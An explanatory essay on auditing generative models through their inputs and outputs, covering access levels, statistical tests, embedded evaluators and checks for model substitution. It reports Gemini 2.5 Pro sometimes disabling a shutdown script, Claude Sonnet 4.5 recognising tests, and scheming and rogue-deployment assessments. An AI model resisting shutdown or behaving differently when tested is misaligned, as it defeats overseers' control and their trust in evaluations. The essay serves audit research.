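# Analysing generative models through inputs and outputs alone: the case for black-box methods and the questions they can answer

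## What an analyst with only inputs and outputs can see

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to an input. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text. Developers train them on very large collections of documents by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. The trained model uses these weights to perform layers of calculations on each input, and the intermediate results are called activations. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send inputs and receive outputs.

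Black-box analysis studies a model through its inputs and outputs alone. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for a serious audit, and part of the disagreement is about what information inputs and outputs provide.

### One answer is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token at random in line with those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *q* is the product of these steps:

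P(*y* | *q*) = p(*y*₁ | *q*) × p(*y*₂ | *q*, *y*₁) × p(*y*₃ | *q*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

A query is everything the analyst sends to the model, including instructions and the earlier turns of a conversation. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a query, and these probabilities make up the response distribution for that query. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) defines a model *f* as a random mapping from a finite set of queries to a finite set of responses, where repeated responses to the query *q* are independent draws from a distribution P_*f*(*q*). To an analyst with black-box access, the model is the full list of these distributions, one per query.

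A single answer reveals little about the distribution it came from. Suppose a model, asked whether a certain contract clause is enforceable, answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. An analyst who asks once gets one fluent answer, and its wording may not reveal how evenly the model's answers are split. Sixty percent of the time, that answer would match the one from a second model that always says "yes".

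### Degrees of access

Black-box access lets an analyst send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing else. White-box access lets the analyst read and change the model's weights and activations. Grey-box access covers everything in between. The terms come from software testing and security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI audits. The paper counts fine-tuning as a white-box power, but a customer who fine-tunes through an API never sees the weights, so that kind of fine-tuning fits better under grey-box access. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

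The least an analyst can have is **one text answer**. It proves that the response has a probability above zero, which is a real finding if the response is one that should never occur. Even this minimum has shrunk, because current models usually generate a long stretch of reasoning before the visible answer and providers withhold it. The interface in OpenAI's *Create a model response* supplies reasoning tokens in encrypted form, and according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* so does the API for Claude. What the analyst samples is then an average over all the reasoning that might have come first:

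P(answer | *q*) = Σ P(reasoning | *q*) × P(answer | *q*, reasoning)

**Repeated samples** let an analyst estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. If a model answers "yes" with probability *p*, the share of yeses in *n* independent answers has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.6, that is about five percentage points at 100 samples and half a point at 10,000. Any API that accepts the same query twice allows this, so the limit is the analyst's budget. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, at which 10,000 answers of 500 tokens cost $200.

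**Log-probabilities** can replace much of that sampling. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, often with the same figure for a few other likely tokens. If the first token of an answer is "Yes" with a log-probability of −0.51, its probability is e^−0.51, or 0.60. A hundred samples would give only a rough estimate of this probability, but the analyst gets it from one call. This counts as grey-box access because it exposes part of the computation behind the text.

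Providers have been withdrawing access to log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they work only with reasoning switched off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. When a developer later asked on Google's forum where the feature had gone (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Even if log-probabilities were available, hidden reasoning would limit their use, because they would describe the answer given one particular stretch of reasoning, and another call might reason differently.

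**Prefill** and **raw text completion** give the analyst more control over the input. In a chat interface, the analyst sends a list of messages, and the provider's software joins them into one string with markers showing who is speaking. With prefill, the analyst also writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. With raw completion, the analyst writes the entire string, including the markers, as in the older of two Claude interfaces that Anthropic describes in its documentation. Both methods are still black-box access because they reveal nothing extra about a given response, but they widen the range of possible queries. If a model almost always opens with a refusal, for example, the analyst can start its answer with "The steps are as follows" and sample continuations that ordinary queries would almost never reach.

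This control is disappearing too. In July 2026, Google stopped supporting prefill for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. For these models, its API also ignores temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* also lists prefill as an error. On Claude Fable 5.2, customers can edit the conversation that precedes an earlier block of reasoning only if they let the API discard that block. Anthropic's stated reason is distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. A forum user's list in *With gpt-4o being deprecated* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for three of OpenAI's old raw-completion models.

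**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on chosen examples. An analyst can use it to test whether a model can do a task it refuses, since a little training often removes the refusal. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. According to the software company Tessl, Google and Anthropic still offered fine-tuning to enterprise customers in May, through Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock.

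**Full weights** give an analyst all of the above, plus the activations and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight or activation would alter the output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of GPT-6, Claude or Gemini. Google does release the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and vLLM's *Gemma 4 Usage Guide* explains how to run them on local hardware. The smallest needs one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

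In late 2026, sampled text is all that an outside analyst can rely on getting from the leading commercial models. A method that needs log-probabilities or prefill may work on a provider's cheaper model but fail on its flagship.

### What can and cannot be told apart

If two models have the same response distribution for every query, no black-box method can tell them apart. An analyst sends a query, reads the response, and uses it to choose the next query, until the budget runs out. The probability of any transcript is the product of the probabilities of the responses in it. Because these probabilities are the same for both models, each transcript is equally probable under both, however large the budget. Any rule for interpreting transcripts will therefore reach each verdict with the same probability whichever model produced them.

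Models with the same output distributions may still differ inside. Reordering the units in a layer of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. In theory, two developers could also produce the same distributions through different training, and no query would then show which training a model had received.

Conversely, if the output distributions differ for even one query, an analyst who sends that query often enough will see the difference in the output frequencies. In principle, an analyst can therefore find every difference in behaviour.

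In practice, to tell two models apart, the analyst has to find a query on which they differ. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible queries of twenty tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million tokens at a time. If the analyst draws queries at random and a share ρ of them shows no difference between the models, the probability that *m* queries all miss the difference is ρ^*m*. Bringing that probability below 1% takes 44 queries if one query in ten shows the difference, and about 4.6 million if one in a million does.

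Helm and colleagues prove a similar bound for the task of assigning a new model to one of two classes, given a collection of models already sorted into them. They break the differences between models into *r* directions and write ρ_ℓ for the probability that a random query does not detect differences along direction ℓ. The probability that the answers to *m* random queries allow the analyst to do no better than guessing is at most ρ₁^*m* + … + ρ_*r*^*m*, plus a term that vanishes as the number of sorted models grows. In the worst case, every query is a separate direction, and the analyst has to cover the whole query space.

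An analyst can tell models apart much more accurately by asking about the topic on which their training differed. In one of their experiments, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, into 100 variants on questions from Yahoo Answers. The training data of 50 variants included the topic "Politics & Government", and a classifier had to identify those 50 from the variants' answers to a set of queries. It made the fewest errors when all the queries were about politics, more when half were, and the most when the queries concerned topics absent from all the training data. This order was the same for every number of queries tested. Even with the unrelated queries, the classifier did better than guessing on average, perhaps because topics overlap, as when a question about sport involves betting law.

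That last result is encouraging for differences that training spreads widely, but it helps little with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues list backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) among the failures that black-box testing does not reliably detect, because evaluators must rely on rules of thumb to decide which inputs to try.

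### Comparing two sets of answers

Once the analyst has chosen a query, the remaining problem is statistical. Two sets of sampled answers will almost never match exactly, even if they come from the same model. A two-sample test is a rule for deciding whether the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Suppose an analyst puts the same yes-or-no question twenty times to each of two endpoints, A and B, and reports a difference when the counts of "yes" are at least seven apart. A gives 14 yeses and B gives 6, so the analyst reports a difference. How far to trust that report depends partly on how often the rule produces false positives, which are reports of a difference where none exists. If both endpoints answer "yes" half the time, the rule still reports a difference in about 4% of comparisons. Testing many queries therefore needs care, because a hundred separate questions of this kind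 put to two identical models would produce about four false positives.

Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. If A's true rate is 70% and B's is 30%, the rule detects the difference about 70% of the time. If the rates are 55% and 45%, its power falls to about 8%, so failing to find a difference is very weak evidence that there is none. Detecting that smaller gap with 80% power, at the customary false-positive rate of 5%, takes about 390 answers from each endpoint. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large requires four times as many answers.

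Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting them does not work. Analysts usually convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each set of answers becomes a set of points. Helm and colleagues mention the energy distance as a suitable measure of the gap between two such sets. Its square is twice the average distance between a point from A and a point from B, minus the average distance between two points from A, minus the same average for B. The result is zero exactly when the two distributions of points are the same. To test for a difference, the analyst shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the answers many times and recomputes the distance after each shuffle. If the real labelling gives a larger value than 95% of the shuffles, the analyst reports a difference.

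The embedding can hide differences between texts. Two prescriptions that differ only in the dose may have nearly identical embeddings, and detecting such a difference will take far more samples. If two texts have exactly the same embedding, no number of samples will distinguish them.

### The model and the system around it

So far "the model" has meant whatever answers the query. Behind a commercial API that is a system with several parts. The provider, or a company building on the provider's service, may put a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) in front of the query. Software may search a collection of documents and add what it finds. Filters may block the input or the output. If *s* is the system prompt and *D*(*q*) the retrieved documents, the analyst who sends *q* samples from

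P_system(*q*) = filter[ P_model(*s*, *D*(*q*), *q*) ]

and has no direct view of P_model. The reasoning about distinguishability carries over unchanged, but it now applies to systems. Two endpoints can run identical weights and differ because of one line in a system prompt. A filter can also make two different models look alike on the very queries where they differ most. Casper and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of black-box audits, since an auditor cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it.

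Current services can place several steps between the analyst and the model. Claude Fable 5.1 runs behind safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request. The API labels such a refusal with a category, which the analyst cannot verify, and a customer can arrange for a different model to answer instead. The model named in a request also may not be the one that replies. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

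Often the system is the right thing to study, because it is what users meet. Two of Helm and colleagues' auditing tasks are to find system prompts that instruct a model to persuade users covertly, and to find retrieval systems that can reach restricted documents. But an analyst can go wrong by drawing conclusions about the weights from measurements of the system. Someone who holds the weights can remove each layer of the system and test again. An analyst using an API can vary only the parts that the provider lets customers control, and must assume that the rest stays the same between queries.

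## Why build methods that need only inputs and outputs

Anyone with a model's full weights can run every test that an API allows, so black-box methods offer no extra information. People build them because they hope the methods will apply more widely or require fewer resources, or because outsiders can access only a model's inputs and outputs. The hope for wider application predates today's chatbots.

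### Separating the explanation from the model

In 2016, people who needed to understand a model's predictions mostly chose a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argued that engineers should instead use the most accurate model available, however complicated, and explain its predictions afterwards by treating it as a function from inputs to outputs. Such an explanation is model-agnostic, meaning it assumes nothing about the model's architecture (the design of its internal calculations).

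Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate what simple models give up with the task of deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules, and words change one another's meaning, as "not" does with "bad". Keeping the explanation separate from the model also lets the analyst suit it to the reader. People vary greatly in how many rules they will accept. They mention one case in which 41 rules were too many, and a user who worked patiently through 29,050.

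For anyone who works with current models, two other reasons matter more: a team that replaces its model can keep its way of explaining predictions, and a team choosing between two models can explain both in the same terms. One demonstration applied LIME, which perturbs an input and fits a simple formula to the results, to two very different classifiers on the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier added up a weight for each word, and the other was a neural network that computed on embeddings. LIME produced a small chart of word weights for each.

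The network's chart also shows a weakness. It gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad" because the two words together made the sentence positive. A reader who took the chart as a general description of the network would conclude that it treats "bad" as a positive word. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, that a complex model may be hard to understand as a whole, and that the law may require exact explanations in some fields.

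They were arguing against simple models, though, not against opening up a complex model and studying its parts. Their paper gives little reason to prefer outputs to weights when both are available.

### Four meanings of "general"

People who call black-box methods general may be making any of four claims, and a method can satisfy one of them without the others.

**Black-box methods would still work if the architecture changed.** Interpretability research on language models has mostly studied the transformer, the architecture most of them use. If the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe works in some other way, tools for interpreting transformers may fail on it, and researchers may have little time to build new ones. Methods that only send inputs and read outputs would work immediately. This argument assumes that internal tools are hard to adapt and that the architecture will change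 before the first dangerous systems are built. Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts the second assumption, at least if powerful AI comes soon, and expects those systems to look much like current language models. Even a modest chance of a new architecture would justify some black-box research, but it would not show that most researchers should do it.

**The method works on closed models.** This advantage comes from the access a method needs, not from whether it works across architectures. For example, a test could identify a model by its mistakes on strings that one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits in an odd way. The test is black-box because it needs only text in and text out, but it isn't model-agnostic because it would be useless on a model that reads text letter by letter. For outside researchers, access is the most pressing of the four considerations,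 since the leading companies keep their best models' weights private.

**Black-box methods can test whole systems.** Gradients and activations describe only the language model, but harm may come from how the model interacts with the search engine, filter and other software around it. Queries test all of these together, so they cannot isolate the part that failed. If a customer-service assistant gives a stranger someone's home address, the transcript will not show whether the search engine retrieved a file it should not have or the filter failed to block the answer.

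**Black-box methods can compare systems that work differently inside.** An analyst can send the same thousand questions to a transformer, a model with a different architecture and a help desk staffed by people, then count the errors each makes. Internal measurements rarely allow this comparison, because a unit in one network usually has no counterpart in another.

### Objections to the argument from generality

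Many white-box methods work on more than one architecture, contrary to what the claim about architectures implies. Any network trained by gradient descent has gradients. Any layered network has activations, and a researcher can use them to train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts, for example, whether the input mentions France.

The history of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, provides some evidence about how well methods that use a model's internals transfer to new kinds of model. On image models, as Casper and colleagues recount, researchers calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. This approach was harder to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Researchers adapted it after a good deal of extra work, for example by using gradients to decide which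 words to swap. A new architecture would probably cause a similar delay, during which researchers would have to rely mostly on black-box methods. This is a reason to maintain those methods, but it does not imply that all the present work on internals might be wasted.

Black-box methods also need adapting to different types of data. LIME explains a prediction about a text by removing words, but for a photograph it has to remove patches of neighbouring pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues could summarise a text model by selecting a few representative explanations, but they did not know how to extend this to images or tables.

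Generality also limits what these methods can establish, because very little is true of every system that turns inputs into outputs. One can treat any deterministic model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer. Many of the best-known theorems about Turing machines are negative, such as the proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Casper and colleagues describe a similar practical limit, that without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

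Black-box methods cannot guarantee how a model will behave on all inputs, but they can support some statistical claims. Suppose an analyst draws 3,000 queries at random from a month of customers' questions and the model gives no harmful answers. The analyst can then be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers to such questions is below 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer in 95% or more of such samples. This works for any model, as long as the draws are independent and the system stays the same. But the result covers only the kinds of questions that customers asked that month, not the different ones an attacker will ask.

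Explanations based only on inputs and outputs have the same limit. For example, a spam filter might accept every message from a known address and judge the rest by their wording. An analyst takes a message from a known address, changes its words one at a time, sees no effect, and reports that the filter ignores wording. The observations are accurate, but the conclusion is false because the filter does check the wording of messages from unknown addresses. Someone who could read the filter's code would see both rules. For large neural networks, this advantage is still mostly hypothetical. Researchers have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues call scaling up such analysis an open challenge.

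### What a black-box method still assumes

A method that ignores a model's architecture can still have many other requirements. LIME, for example, measures how a numerical output, such as the probability that a sentence is positive, changes with the input. A chatbot returns text, so the analyst first has to turn that text into a number, perhaps by measuring how far its embedding lies from that of the original answer. LIME also needs a list of features to change and a rule for how close a changed input is to the original, and different choices may produce a different explanation.

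A model's measured failure rate often comes from a judge, usually another language model with instructions for grading answers, and comparisons between models depend heavily on that judge. Suppose two models each give bad medical advice in 5% of their answers, and the judge catches all of it. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's good answers and 6% of the second's, because it penalizes the second model's rambling style. The analyst would measure failure rates of 6.9% and 10.7% for two models that are equally safe. Collecting more samples would make these figures more precise but would not correct the judge's errors.

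The models must also receive comparable inputs, and hidden system prompts or ignored temperature settings can prevent this.

Black-box analysts can easily overlook their assumption that a model responds to them as it would to anyone else. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported evidence against this assumption. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, its researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. White-box analysts face this problem too, since they also have to choose inputs, but they have more ways to look for it.

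### Trying the cheap method first

A separate argument for black-box methods does not depend on their generality. They are often quick and need few resources, so researchers should try them before anything more elaborate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this policy, which it calls method minimalism, when it stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal.

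One of the team's investigations shows how the policy works. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, maths problems to solve in a computer terminal. The model saw a notice that the machine would shut down before all the problems were finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like an AI system resisting human control.

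White-box analysis of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model was struggling to reconcile an instruction to finish the problems with an instruction to accept the shutdown. To test whether this conflict explained its behaviour, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then complied every time, and the team did not investigate further.

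An outside analyst could repeat only part of this today. Anyone can edit a prompt and count the results, but the idea for the edit came from the model's reasoning, which providers can read but now commonly withhold from customers.

Preferring the simplest adequate method does not always favour black-box methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests fell to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%, which the original test scores alone would not have revealed.

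The Google DeepMind team also applied its standard to its own research. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that people can try to interpret one by one. The team expected classifiers that used these features to work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, and the team moved most of its effort to other research.

Some researchers think valuable work is lost when methods that read a model's internals must beat prompts on a benchmark. Such a method takes longer to build than a prompt takes to write, and researchers will abandon it if it loses, even if it has taught them something about how the model works. Over time, the field will keep whatever raises scores, and researchers may come to treat a higher score as proof that they understand the model.

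The worry is reasonable, but some benchmarks do measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. Anyone can also test a claim about how a model works by using it to predict what the model will do on new inputs. The Google DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such targets, but it expects that too many will want to do so.

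Method minimalism is good advice for an auditor with a specific question and a deadline, but it is less useful for deciding which research to fund. A technique that performs worse than prompting this year may later answer questions that prompting cannot.

### Why auditors ask for more than outputs

A developer can use the generality of black-box methods as a political argument for limiting what auditors may see. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

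One argument for white-box access is that queries can reveal a failure but never rule one out, whereas knowledge of the computation might supply evidence that the failure is absent. For example, an auditor with black-box access who is checking whether a model panders to its users' politics can only collect its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so cannot adapt to them.

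The logic is sound, but the classifier will rarely fail. A model that reads "I am a conservative" will usually carry that information somewhere in its activations, if only to answer later questions about it. When the classifier detects it, the auditor will still have to find out whether the model uses it to pander. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since a better classifier might have succeeded.

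Attacks are a stronger argument for white-box access. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two older models, by running white-box searches on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Other black-box attacks use thousands of queries to estimate gradients that anyone with the weights could compute exactly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They add that black-box searches tend to produce ordinary sentences, while white-box searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of typing, so the two approaches find different failures.

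Audits through an API are also easier to game. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. When a black-box audit does find a failure, it gives the developer little beyond more training examples, and training on them may fix only those cases.

Developers worry that wider access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest an API through which auditors run white-box analyses on the developer's own servers, without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also call for evaluations that go deeper than black-box methods, and examine how to protect the model's secrets when evaluators work remotely.

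The paper by Casper and colleagues recommends that every audit state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how much they can conclude from a clean result. The paper does not show that black-box audits are worthless.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading AI companies began to promise outsiders much more access. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. People in the field call this embedded evaluation. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day.

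Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such access is meant to fix. Apollo tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company was about to release. But companies use their models internally long before release, and a scheming model might try to corrupt its successor's training during that time. Much of the risk also depends on the company, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo is also concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use.

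These problems require different kinds of access. An evaluator could look for dangerous behaviour before release with ordinary queries, if the company allowed queries that early. Investigating gaps in monitoring requires documents and conversations with staff. Only evaluation awareness gives a direct reason to look inside the model, and Apollo Research (2026) had already used it in May to argue for white-box access. According to a July post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, testing a checkpoint would miss a scheming model only if the model judged well when to misbehave and its reasoning was also too obscure for analysts to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

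In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls:

- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests found no tendency towards it;
- no model attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

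A customer with an API key can gather evidence on the tests, and hardly any on the other three.

Some findings have depended on information that no customer has. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, drew on non-public material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. Querying the public models could not have settled this, because the answer depends on the agents' permissions and supervision inside the companies.

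Outside assessors can get deeper access to a model without getting its weights. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It will be able to sample from the run's checkpoints, read rollouts (records of the model's attempts at tasks) and see what OpenAI's misalignment monitors recorded. The quoted list of what METR can access mentions neither weights nor activations. Sampling from a checkpoint is black-box access to a model that the public cannot query, and rollouts are inputs and outputs that someone else has already collected.

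Among the other assessors, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will be able to examine models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and to question researchers.

Black-box methods will remain useful to evaluators who work inside a company. For example, an evaluator can put the same queries to fifty checkpoints, without adapting the method to each one, and see roughly when in training a behaviour appeared.

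Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Anthropic has described its own arrangement in broader terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". That could be a large change from an earlier engagement, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published five days after the announcement. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

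*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Casper co-wrote it. Others distrust embedding. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to Anthropic's plan to keep a right of redaction, even though Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

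Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has similar limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still tell readers how these restrictions affected its conclusions.

An analyst who buys access to an API needs no special agreement with the developer and can publish the queries with the answers. Publishing both matters more while the science is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and warns against relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. The API analyst sees much less than an evaluator embedded at the developer, but other people can repeat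 the queries for as long as the provider keeps the model available.

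## Checking which model an API is serving

A customer who requests a model by name cannot see which model answers. The company running the model is often not its developer. Many providers sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and relays resell access to dozens of models, including Claude and GPT, through a single interface.

A provider can save money by changing what it serves. It can quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, but this can make its answers worse. A relay can send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adds that providers may watermark a model's text, fine-tune the model or implement a sampling setting incorrectly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that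 blocked the most likely tokens. The company took weeks to detect it, even though some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### From two sets of answers to a verdict

An audit for substitution usually runs as follows:

1. Obtain a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the reference is normally the developer's own API.
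2. Choose the prompts and the settings, such as temperature and maximum length, and use them for both endpoints.
3. Sample answers from the reference and the suspect.
4. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Measure the same distance for honest endpoints, and set a threshold that they rarely exceed.
6. Flag the suspect if its distance exceeds the threshold.

The main difficulty is setting the threshold. The simplest way is to compare two sets of samples from the reference model. This accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the different hardware, software or default settings that an honest provider may use.

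### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two answers from one model should resemble each other about as much as either resembles an answer from a faithful copy. The test that Gao and colleagues chose, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures departures from this. It works like the energy distance, but with similarities in place of distances:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(*y*, *y*′)] + E[k(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[k(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are independent answers from the reference P, *z* and *z*′ are independent answers from the suspect Q, and E stands for an average. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. Their string kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

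k(*y*, *z*) = Σ_*i* 1{*y_i* = *z_i*}

Suppose we ask each endpoint to flip a coin, and the reference answers "heads" 90% of the time and the suspect 50%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two suspect answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a suspect answer with the same probability. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if both endpoints answered "heads" 90% of the time.

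When there are several prompts, the auditor averages the discrepancy across them. To estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce, the auditor draws two sets of answers from the reference, computes the discrepancy between them, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these discrepancies that are at least as large as the suspect's.

Because the kernel compares each position separately, it misses some differences in how positions depend on each other. Suppose one model outputs the result of a single fair coin flip twice, while another outputs the results of two independent flips. Both models produce "heads" half the time at each position, so the discrepancy is zero. Other kernels can detect every difference in principle, but they need many more samples.

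In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantised and watermarked versions of five open models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a change that most users would accept.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, and counted it as deviating only if it differed from both. Eleven deviated, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any change that could alter the answers. The results are now dated, but they showed that an outsider could run this kind of audit for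 less than a dollar.

### One answer per prompt

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider may notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API, because the auditor samples repeatedly from a local copy of the claimed model instead.

For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the API and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score all 101. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so answers with many tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model score high. The auditor records *r*, the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.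 If the API serves the claimed model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local scores, so over many prompts the values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far *n* such values, sorted from smallest to largest, depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ_*i* ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍*ᵢ*₎)²

With four prompts, values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61, which an endpoint serving the claimed model would exceed less than 5% of the time. Real audits used 100 prompts from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

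Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that send only some requests to a substitute model. Averaged over substitution rates from 0% to 100%, the power to detect a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B was 39% for the rank test and 21% for MMD. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, both tests stayed below 10%. One commercial service dropped the space at the start of each answer, a harmless quirk to which the rank test was less sensitive than MMD. MMD flagged that service every time because the missing space shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the service 21% of the time.

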